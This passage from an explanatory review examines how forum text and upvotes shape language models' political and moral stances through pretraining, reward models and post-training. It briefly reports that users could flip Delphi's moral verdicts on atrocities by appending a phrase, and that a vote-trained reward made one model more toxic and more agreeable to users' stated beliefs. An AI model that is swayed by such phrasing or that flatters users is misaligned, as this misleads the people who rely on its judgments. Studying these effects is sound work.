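Jiang and colleagues then had both models complete sentences about 30 people and groups, such as Joe Biden, feminists and big business, 1,000 times each. They used the average sentiment of the completions to predict which party's supporters had rated each person or group more favourably in a national survey. With the best prompt, the predictions were right for about 29 of the 30 (97%).

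Two simpler methods did almost as well. Averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned the person or group got 28 right. So did GPT-3 Curie, a larger model with no extra partisan training, when the prompt began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican" and used the best of four wordings. With the other three wordings it got 25. General pretraining had evidently taught it a good deal about both parties, and a few words in the prompt were enough to make it answer as one or the other. The test only measures which party likes a person or group more, so it doesn't show whether the models learned how divided each party was. It also doesn't measure moral judgments, which are different from feelings about people and groups.

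Later studies applied the approach to online communities and newer models. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) trained models to answer as a community would. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) did this for Reddit communities about politics and about diet, which is close to the question of eating meat. But GPT-4o generated both the training examples and the test questions, so the results may partly reflect how GPT-4o portrays the communities.

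In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compared forum text with news using six corpora of about equal size. Three came from Reddit and three from news outlets, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus from each source. The centrist Reddit corpus came from subreddits that weren't about politics. They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, then continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa on each corpus. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

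They measured the models' stances with the political compass test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. Some statements are about economics, and others are plainly moral, such as the claim that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The test gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10, and higher numbers mean more conservative or right-wing.

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most other shifts were fairly small. The table shows the average size of RoBERTa's changes.

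| Score | After training on Reddit | After training on news |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Economic | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Reddit had more influence on social questions, and news had more on economic ones. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because news outlets often report on the economy, while people on social media argue more about social issues. Most contested moral questions are social, so forum text may influence a model's answers to them more than the same amount of news would.

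The six-point shift in RoBERTa's social score could exaggerate the change in its probabilities. The researchers scored each answer by comparing the total probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "disagree" and taking the side with the larger total. A change from 45% to 55% agreement would therefore turn a "disagree" into an "agree". If this happens on many statements, modest changes in probability can produce a large change in the score.

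Feng and colleagues also tried to create an extreme model by training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text, but it didn't approach either end of the scale. We would expect this from the next-token objective, because a left-leaning subreddit also contains dissent, jokes and unrelated chat, and training a model to match that text doesn't push it to become more extreme than the text.

A forum's views can influence a model's judgments even on tasks that don't involve stating an opinion. When the researchers trained the versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the left-leaning Reddit version scored 89.8 on posts targeting Black people and 85.1 on posts targeting white people. The right-leaning Reddit version scored 88.0 and 86.9. These differences are small.

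Elbouanani and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which are much newer than RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained copies of each model on political content from the same set of 52,304 articles in either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. They then repeated the debates with simulated users and measured how much more often each copy accepted left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users'. For the smaller model, the gap was 13.1 percentage points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after Grokipedia. For the larger one, it was 8.6 and 0.1.

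This is good evidence that political text can cause such a lean, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a matching correlation in full-sized corpora. But an encyclopedia is a different kind of source from a forum, and the experiment measured how readily models accept political arguments, which isn't quite the same as the stances they take when asked.

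### Popular tweets and "brain rot"

In all these experiments, the researchers varied whose text a model learned from, whereas votes choose among texts by how readers reacted to them. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came closer to testing that kind of selection. From a collection of one million public Twitter posts, they built two sets of training text:

- The "junk" set contained posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total.
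- The control set contained posts longer than 100 tokens with no such reactions at all.

Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, which is very little by pretraining standards. The researchers continued pretraining four models on either set or on mixtures of the two, then gave every model the same short instruction training. The table shows results for two of the models. The reasoning test consists of school science questions that the model should work through step by step, and a higher score is better. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in various situations, and a higher score means more of the undesirable trait.

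| Model and test | Original model | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, psychopathy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, narcissism | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.3 |

About half of the jump in Llama's psychopathy score also appeared after training on the control posts, which nobody had liked or shared, so some of the damage came from the further training itself or from tweets in general. Training on the control posts lowered Llama's narcissism score but raised Qwen2.5's. Qwen2.5's psychopathy score hardly moved after training on either set of posts, so popular text does not always give models a worse character.

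The loss of reasoning ability was more consistent, since all four models did worse after junk posts than after control posts. Most of Llama's mistakes involved skipping some or all of the reasoning. A model trained on short posts might well learn to answer briefly, so the researchers also tested popularity and length separately. Llama's two versions differed by 16.6 points on the reasoning test when posts were selected by popularity alone, and by 10.0 points when they were selected by length alone. Popularity therefore seems to have an effect separate from that of length.

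It is less clear what that effect consists of. Popular posts probably differ from ignored ones in topic, author and purpose, and the researchers didn't hold topic constant. In the main comparison, the junk posts were also angrier and more negative in tone than the control posts.

The study offers only indirect evidence about voted moral debates. Twitter engagement isn't a vote score, and people may retweet out of outrage as easily as approval. The researchers also compared posts at opposite extremes, whereas Dolma's threshold separates comments that scored 2 from those that scored 3. They didn't measure moral stances, and a higher psychopathy score doesn't show how a model would answer questions about abortion or the death penalty.

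No published experiment appears to have varied the votes while keeping the forum and topic fixed. Researchers could take r/ChangeMyView threads on assisted dying, train one copy of a model on the higher-scoring comments and another on the lower-scoring ones, and compare the copies' stances. They would have to match the comments for length and time of posting. Because both copies would be trained to predict the next token, they should support assisted dying about equally often if the same share of comments favoured it in both groups, even if one copy sounded more polished. If voters had favoured one side, the copies' stances should differ by roughly as much as the two groups of comments do.

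## Training a model directly on votes and verdicts

When developers use votes only to select text, the model learns only from the comments. Some developers train on the votes themselves, using them in place of comparisons by paid raters to build the preference model that guides an assistant's post-training. On a question such as assisted dying, where readers may vote partly based on which side a comment takes, training on votes could make the assistant more one-sided than the forum was.

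### From two scores to a training pair

Suppose someone replies to a post at noon and the reply ends up with a score of 12. Another reply arrives at two o'clock and ends up with 40. The training pair consists of the post and both replies, with the two o'clock reply marked as preferred. The preference model gives each reply a number, called its reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into a probability:

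P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of replies A and B. The probability that readers prefer A depends only on how far r_A exceeds r_B. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the reply readers preferred. This loss resembles the pretraining loss but applies to pairs of replies instead of tokens.

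To correct for the advantage of early replies, Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta included a pair in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset only if the higher-scoring reply was posted later. The dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the dataset covers only helpfulness, not harmlessness.

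The age correction does not address partisan voting. If most voters favour assisted dying and vote by side, a late comment in favour can get more votes than an earlier and better comment against. The pair then qualifies as training data, and the preference model learns to rate the weaker argument higher.

Community size is another problem, because a score of 40 is high in a small subreddit and ordinary in a huge one. Comparing replies to the same post largely solves this, since the replies had a similar audience. Scott and Roberts (2026) label comments one at a time in *KARMA*, so they need a different correction. They count a comment as successful if its score is at least 40% of its parent's. A comment with 20 points under a parent with 40 succeeds, while one with 200 points under a parent with 1,000 does not. This rule may penalise dissent, since people who upvoted a defence of the death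 penalty are unlikely to upvote the rebuttal beneath it.

Ordinary pairs also omit how close the scores were. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give an example from the Stanford dataset, a thread about using less sugar in recipes, where four comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. Training treats 15 against 14 exactly like 101 against 9. Cho and colleagues instead train towards a target probability of

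(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two comments' votes and the developer chooses c. With c = 1, the target is 0.91 for 101 against 9 but only 0.52 for 15 against 14, which calls for almost no gap in reward. In their tests on this dataset, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters beat its starting version in 51.8% of comparisons after training with these targets, and in 42.1% after ordinary direct preference optimisation. For a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

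The formula treats the scores as if each reader had chosen between the two comments. On Reddit a reader can upvote both, so scores of 15 and 14 don't necessarily mean that readers were divided. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) drops every pair in which the higher score is less than twice the lower. This removes a lot of noise, but on a divided question it may also remove many of the pairs that would have shown the division.

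### What a reward does to a 60/40 split

Next-token prediction trains a model to match the split of opinion in its training text, whereas maximising a reward can push the model further towards one side. If answers in favour of assisted dying earn even slightly more, a model can maximise its average reward by giving only those answers.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and multiply it by a number β. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give the solution:

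new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger change.

In an invented example, a model answers "yes" to a moral question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and "yes" wins 80% of the vote pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 1, the solution multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4, from 1.5 to 6, so the split becomes about 86/14. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 4² = 16, which gives odds of 24 and a split of 96/4.

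| β | Odds of "yes" multiplied by | New split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75/25 |
| 1 | 4 | 86/14 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 96/4 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | almost 100/0 |

A 60% majority can win 80% of pairs because comparing comments in pairs magnifies the majority's advantage. If six randomly chosen members of a 60/40 forum vote on each comment, and all vote by side, the majority's comment wins about 81% of the pairs that aren't tied. With ten voters it wins 86%, and with 100 it wins more than 99%. If half of the ten voters ignore sides and vote at random, the figure falls to 70%. A large audience that votes by side could turn a modest majority into a nearly unanimous set of training pairs.

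When one side wins every pair, training can keep widening the reward gap without limit, as Cho and colleagues point out for direct preference optimisation. Their softer targets never reach 1, which prevents this.

In theory, direct preference optimisation has the same solution as reward maximisation with a KL penalty, and developers often choose a small β. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used 0.1. Training usually ends long before the model reaches the theoretical solution, so the actual effect would be much smaller than the last row of the table shows. The example also assumes that the reward depends only on which side an answer takes. A real preference model also responds to length, tone and evidence, so a well-written minority answer could receive a higher reward than a careless majority one.

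Yuan and colleagues show that if a model already gives the same mix of answers as people do, any reward that differs between answers will move it away from that mix. A reward can also bring a model closer to people's mix if the model starts out with a different one. If the public split 75/25 on the question in the example, the model would match the public exactly at β = 2, but only by coincidence, because the forum's votes contain no information about the public's split.

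They tested the idea on answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They trained two assistants on answers written by people, weighting all answers equally in some runs and giving more weight to answers with more votes in others. In all four combinations of model and site, the vote-weighted version was worse at predicting unseen human answers. Favouring the less popular answers had the same effect, and so did shuffling the weights at random in 40 further runs. Unequal weighting was therefore enough to make the models fit the range of human answers less well, regardless of what voters preferred.

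The effect of direct preference optimisation depended on the starting model. Models that had first learned to imitate the human answers moved away from them in all four combinations. Ordinary assistants moved closer to the human answers in three of the four, probably because the training pairs also gave them human writing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues compared whole answers, mostly to factual and technical questions, so their results don't show that minority stances on moral questions became rarer.

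### Pretraining a preference model on forum votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained preference models on forum votes before training them on smaller, purpose-made datasets, so that they would need fewer paid comparisons. They built pairs from three sources.

| Source | Training pairs | Text marked as better |
|---|---|---|
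| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with more upvotes, with a bonus if the questioner accepted it |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor had undone suspected vandalism |

For Stack Exchange, they scored each answer by the logarithm of its upvotes, rounded to a whole number. Answers with 500 and 520 upvotes therefore tie and can't form a pair, but answers with 1 and 3 upvotes can. They don't describe any correction for comment age on Reddit.

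They took Reddit comments only from subreddits they considered high-quality, including r/ChangeMyView, r/philosophy and r/relationship_advice. They left out AITA because it overlapped with Commonsense Morality, a dataset of moral judgments they planned to use later. Some moral debate still entered the pairs through r/ChangeMyView. But direct replies there all challenge the post, so comparing their votes teaches a preference model more about how to argue than about which side voters take, though replies further down the thread can come from opposite sides.

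Askell and colleagues then trained the preference models on other tasks, including judging summaries and five sets of ethical questions. Models with more than about a billion parameters learned these tasks from fewer examples if they had first trained on forum votes and Wikipedia edits. The ethical questions, such as whether an action is acceptable, had fixed correct answers, so this is evidence that votes help a model learn moral labels. It doesn't show whether votes make a model one-sided on questions where people disagree.

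The models also did better when this early training taught them simply to tell good text from bad instead of to rank it. The advantage averaged five percentage points when the later task had only 500 pairs. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model may have to unlearn a forum's ranking before it can learn a different one, and an experiment with artificial rankings supported this. A forum's particular preferences may therefore hinder later training more than they help it, though the experiment didn't test how much of those preferences remains afterward.

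Wang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, repeated the approach on a larger scale. They first trained separate copies of the same seven-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum, and compared them on standard tests for preference models. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Reddit | Quora | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbot answers | 55.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 |
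| Answers that are objectively right or wrong | 59.4 | 57.7 | 62.1 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 59.5 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) | 77.0 | 69.0 | 84.4 |

Models trained on Stack Exchange pairs transferred best on every test, while those trained on Reddit pairs predicted people's choices between chatbot answers only slightly better than guessing. Training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone worked almost as well as training on all of Stack Exchange. Much of what transfers is therefore probably a general sense of what makes an answer good, which a model can learn without seeing any moral argument.

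The researchers then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone. More data made the models better at spotting flawed answers, and the largest model also improved at recognising objectively correct ones. The models showed no such improvement on subjective tests, where the "right" answer was the one that people or GPT-4 preferred. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because some of the judges liked longer answers while the models increasingly favoured concise ones.

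These subjective tests measured general preferences between answers, not moral stances. But if more votes can't settle whether a long answer is better than a short one, they are unlikely to settle whether assisted dying is wrong. The lack of improvement isn't evidence against Reddit data in particular, because the large runs didn't use it.

### Whose votes the reward follows

Pooling votes from many communities favours those that supply the most pairs. Suppose comments in favour of assisted dying win 80% of pairs in a large forum but only 20% in a smaller one, and the large forum supplies three quarters of the pairs. Comments in favour then win 65% of all pairs. A preference model that can't tell the forums apart will favour these comments even in the smaller forum, where they usually lose.

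Kumar and colleagues tried to solve this by adding the subreddit's name to each question. They collected about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, using the age correction from the Stanford dataset, and measured how often a preference model identified the higher-scoring comment.

| Subject of the subreddits | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
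| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The subreddit's name helped very little, even in politics. One reason may be that a question's wording often reveals the community. Another is that both comments in a pair come from the same subreddit and may well take the same side, in which case knowing its politics doesn't help to choose between them.

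Including the subreddit's name made more difference when the researchers trained models to write answers. They used direct preference optimisation with and without the name, then asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit. On political questions, GPT-4 chose the answer from the model trained with the name 59.7% of the time. Human judges made the same comparison for eight subreddits. For r/Conservative, they preferred the answer from the model trained with the name in 50.6% of cases and the other answer in 27.6%, with the rest tied. But this comparison used only 29 questions, and many of the judges were not regular members of the communities they judged.

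The answers evidently became better suited to their communities, but an answer can suit r/Conservative through its tone or choice of examples as well as its stance, and the researchers didn't separate these. They also warn that such models could reinforce echo chambers and marginalise members who disagree with their community. Naming the subreddit keeps a large community's preferences from overriding a small one's, but the votes within each community are still combined into a single preference.

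### What else a vote-based reward changes

Training a model on upvotes can change its opinions and also make its answers less helpful. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on the Stanford dataset and had another language model judge how helpful their answers were. All three scored lower than they had before this training, while training on assistant answers compared by instructed annotators steadily improved them. Filtering the Stanford pairs by subject and score didn't close the gap. Reddit scores also reflect humour, visibility and community norms, and forum comments don't sound like an assistant's answers.

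A model trained on votes can also underrate answers that people like. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that a preference model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. The training data for such a model compares only forum users' answers to the same question, so the model may be unreliable on kinds of answer that forums rarely contain, perhaps including the carefully balanced replies that assistants often give about abortion.

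Scott and Roberts wanted to teach models to "read the room". They trained a small preference model on about 360,000 Reddit comments, labelled with the 40% rule, and used it as the reward for training six other models. They trained one version of each on ordinary chatbot conversations and another on Reddit threads. The table gives scores for the largest model in each family, and higher is better. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions.

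| Model and test | Before | After practice on chat | After practice on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, humour recognition | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 |
| LLaMA 8B, humour recognition | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| Pythia 6.9B, humour recognition | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 |
| Falcon 7B, TruthfulQA | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B, TruthfulQA | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B, TruthfulQA | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

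Humour recognition improved in every case, by at most 0.03. TruthfulQA scores fell for all six models after practice on chat but rose for all three Pythia models after practice on Reddit, although the paper's summary reports that factuality fell in all conditions. Every model did slightly worse on the MMLU exam. The declines after practice on chat are the most informative, because those models never trained on Reddit text and could only have picked up its influence through the reward.

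The reward in this study was a probability, so the gap between two answers could not exceed 1. With the β of 0.5 that Scott and Roberts used, the KL solution multiplies the odds by at most e² ≈ 7.4, enough to turn a 60/40 split into about 92/8. The scale of the reward therefore limits narrowing as much as β does.

Scott and Roberts also gave the preference model the subreddit's name and the time of posting. This made it better at predicting scores but worse as a reward. Trained with that reward, Falcon 1B became more toxic and agreed more readily with users' stated beliefs than before any of this training. The preference model had probably learned which communities and hours bring high scores, and these have little to do with whether a reply is good. Accuracy at predicting votes is therefore a poor guide to how a reward will affect an assistant.

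### Models trained on moral verdicts

Other researchers have trained models on moral verdicts instead of upvotes. For Scruples, a dataset published in 2020, Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi collected 32,000 anecdotes from AITA along with 625,000 verdicts. They trained models to predict the full distribution of verdicts for each anecdote. This avoids the exaggeration caused by training on pairs, since a thread that split 60/40 remains a 60/40 example. The models of the time did poorly on the full anecdotes but considerably better on simplified situations.

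Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, reached a much wider audience. Askell and colleagues describe it as "a general-purpose ethical critic". People could type in any action and receive a short verdict such as "It's wrong", with no indication of how many others would disagree. Visitors soon found they could reverse some verdicts by adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy", even to descriptions of atrocities.

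Critics, including Zeerak Talat and colleagues, objected to automating moral judgment at all. They argued that the average opinion of a group of annotators is not a standard of right and wrong, and that a system that presents it as a verdict gives it unearned authority. Delphi's developers replied that it was a research prototype for studying how well models can learn people's moral judgments, and that nobody should use it for advice. They also said that paid crowdworkers in the United States made the judgments, while Reddit supplied only some of the situations. Delphi is therefore weaker evidence about forum verdicts than its association with Reddit suggests.

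The criticism about averages applies to upvotes too, perhaps more strongly. Delphi's crowdworkers knew they were making moral judgments, but someone who upvotes a comment about abortion may have just found it funny.

### Use in working systems

Developers have used votes to train several working systems, usually alongside other data. Wang and colleagues added their Stack Exchange preference model to Qwen's internal post-training pipeline. They trained it further on the company's own comparisons, then used it as the reward for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. QwQ-32B scored 78.1 on creative writing with this reward, compared with 73.5 with a reward that had no forum pretraining. Meta's description of Llama 2 (2023) lists Stack Exchange votes and the Stanford dataset among the training data for its reward models. For most closed models, the developers haven't disclosed whether they used votes.

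Researchers also use votes to train models for narrower tasks. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draft supportive replies for people in distress. They paired replies from a Reddit support community, matching those in the top 2% by score with those in the bottom 15%. Human judges rated the model's drafts above the community's own replies for empathy and safety. Upvotes may be a better guide in this kind of community than in one that argues about the death penalty, because members broadly agree on what a good reply should do.

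None of these studies measured how a vote-based reward changes a model's stances on contested moral questions. Kumar and colleagues came closest with their political subreddits, but they asked which answers would be popular, not which side the answers took. Scott and Roberts left political bias to later work.

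## How far the corpus's stances reach the finished model

A model that picks up a lean on assisted dying from its pretraining text may not show it to users, because post-training may change it. Researchers can trace a stance from the text to the finished model only when the developer has published the data and the model from each stage. Most of these studies measure political stances, though some of their questions, such as those about abortion and the death penalty, are also moral.

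### Political leanings in open corpora

The widest comparison is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, in which Tanise Ceron and colleagues examined Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which have separate training data. For Olmo 3, they could also examine the post-training data. They randomly sampled the larger datasets and kept only English text, excluding code and mathematics, which left between 145,000 and 474,000 documents per dataset.

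Two language models, Qwen and Gemma, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as leaning, that label was used, and if the two gave opposite leanings, Gemma's label was used. On human-labelled news articles, this method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it probably undercounts left-leaning text.

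| Dataset | Use | Share of documents with a lean | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 2.3% | 4.46 |

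The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but what they contain is considerably more one-sided.

Ceron and colleagues used another language model to classify documents as for, against or neutral on eight policy issues, so that they could compare the text with the models' answers. The score for an issue is the number of documents in favour minus the number against, divided by the sum of the two. In the Pile, 2,697 documents supported a "liberal society", meaning civil rights, gender equality and similar causes, and 887 opposed it, for a score of 0.51. Restricting migration had 459 documents in favour and 533 against, for a score of −0.07. A corpus with a clear overall lean can therefore be almost evenly split on a particular issue.

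The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 ways and collected 30 answers each time. They then calculated the correlation between the data's scores and the model's scores across the eight issues. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

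The average correlation was 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and its pretraining corpus, and 0.96 between the fine-tuned model and its example answers. Falcon2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was only 0.66, which could be due to chance, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on each issue, though usually less strongly.

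### Why a correlation of 0.88 is weaker than it looks

Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, so they are imprecise. The plausible range for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

A more serious problem is that the corpora are very similar. Their scores on the eight issues correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second, then the model's correlation with the second must be at least 0.71, even if the model never trained on it. A high correlation therefore can't show which corpus gave a model its stances, let alone which forum within that corpus.

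Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. Suppose a corpus scores 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 on four issues, and a model scores 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. The correlation is 1, although the model is four times as one-sided as its corpus. The correlation of 0.88 is therefore compatible with a lot of narrowing or none.

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish cause. The continued-pretraining experiments described earlier provide better evidence of cause, because researchers changed the text and the model's stances changed with it. But those experiments used far less text than full pretraining, which the correlational study covers.

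### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) reports correlations across more issues and also compares the models with the public. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and voting rights. For each case, a survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 people to choose between two opposing positions. Their answers are stances on legal and political questions, many with moral content.

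The researchers searched five pretraining corpora for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection" and "capital punishment". A language model rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. The researchers then asked eight post-trained models about every case 30 times, with six versions of each question because wording can change a model's answer.

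The corpus and the public sometimes differed sharply. In *Baze v. Rees*, the Supreme Court upheld execution by lethal injection, and 79% of respondents agreed, including 71% of Democrats. The documents in Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, leaned against the decision, with an average score of 2.25. People who write about lethal injection are probably more likely than others to oppose it.

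The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with the stances in Dolma, at 0.57 after fine-tuning and 0.63 after preference optimisation. Squared, these figures mean that the corpus accounts for roughly 32% to 40% of the variation in the models' answers from case to case. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but single court cases are a harder test than broad policy issues, where errors in individual documents and answers average out.

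For most of the models, the decisions with the most public support were not reliably the ones the model's answers supported most. The exceptions were T0, an older model whose answers correlated with those of the whole public, and Llama 3 70B, whose answers correlated with those of Democrats. The lack of correlation in the other models doesn't mean that their answers usually matched the minority's view.

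Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models matched the corpora significantly more closely than they matched people. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo did, but Llama 3 70B did not. As with the eight policy issues, a model can match a corpus it wasn't trained on. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data, but Dolma and two of the other corpora have similar leanings, and GPT-4o's data may well share them.

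### What fine-tuning and preference data change

To find out when stances change during post-training, Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models and measured their stances along the way. They fine-tuned each model on one of two popular datasets, neither of which was designed to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

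WildChat and Alpaca both changed the models' stances, often early in training. On immigration, WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that model's share of neutral answers but raised support for immigration by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets' content. Among examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, so the new models were learning to answer as another assistant did.

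Preference optimisation with standard datasets usually had less effect. The table shows how much support changed, in percentage points, after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The older method uses a separate preference model, and SimPO is a simplified variant of direct preference optimisation.

| Topic | Older method | Direct preference optimisation | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
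| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which fits the figures for abortion but not some of those for climate change. They attribute the generally small effect to the training pairs. The preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same stance and differ in style or length, so training on them does little to shift the model's stance.

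The researchers tested this explanation by creating 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting answer was always preferred, direct preference optimisation raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and the older method left it unchanged. When the opposing answer was preferred, direct preference optimisation shifted the model only partly towards opposition, because few of its answers had opposed immigration initially.

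Pairs of comments from a forum where people vote for their own side would often contain this kind of contrast, with the majority's stance marked as better. Such pairs could change an assistant's stances much more than ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers do.

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate a majority. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three base models on these sets, using either fine-tuning alone or fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both.

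On questions the training data covered, each of these routes made the models more one-sided than the data. The effect was weaker when reinforcement learning came last or when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the data didn't cover, the models still leaned towards the group that had supplied more answers, but less strongly.

This result is somewhat surprising, since fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, which in theory rewards a model for matching the split in its data. Liu and colleagues found exaggerated majorities even in the models' full probabilities, so always choosing the most probable answer doesn't fully explain the result. They don't explain why fine-tuning alone has this effect. It isn't clear that pretraining on forum threads would exaggerate majorities in the same way, because a few hundred survey questions, each repeated in 25 wordings, are very different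 from the varied text of a real corpus.

### What a preference model inherits

Developers usually build a preference model from an existing language model, so it may have leanings from pretraining before it learns from any human comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such leanings in ten leading preference models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

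Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every possible one-word answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same comparisons, and the first gave its highest reward to "Freedom" and the second to "Love". The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original pretrained models assigned to words.

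They then trained preference models on identical data and tracked the gap between Llama and Gemma. It narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In two preference models from other developers, a striking gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have helped preserve it.

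Pretraining can thus influence an assistant both through the base model it is built from and through the preference model that judges its answers. But a preference for "freedom" over "love" doesn't amount to a stance on a contested question such as abortion. Christian and colleagues compared base models without examining their corpora, and Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides their training text. Their study shows that something from before preference training persists, but they didn't trace it to forums or any other source.

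### Moral distinctions in base models

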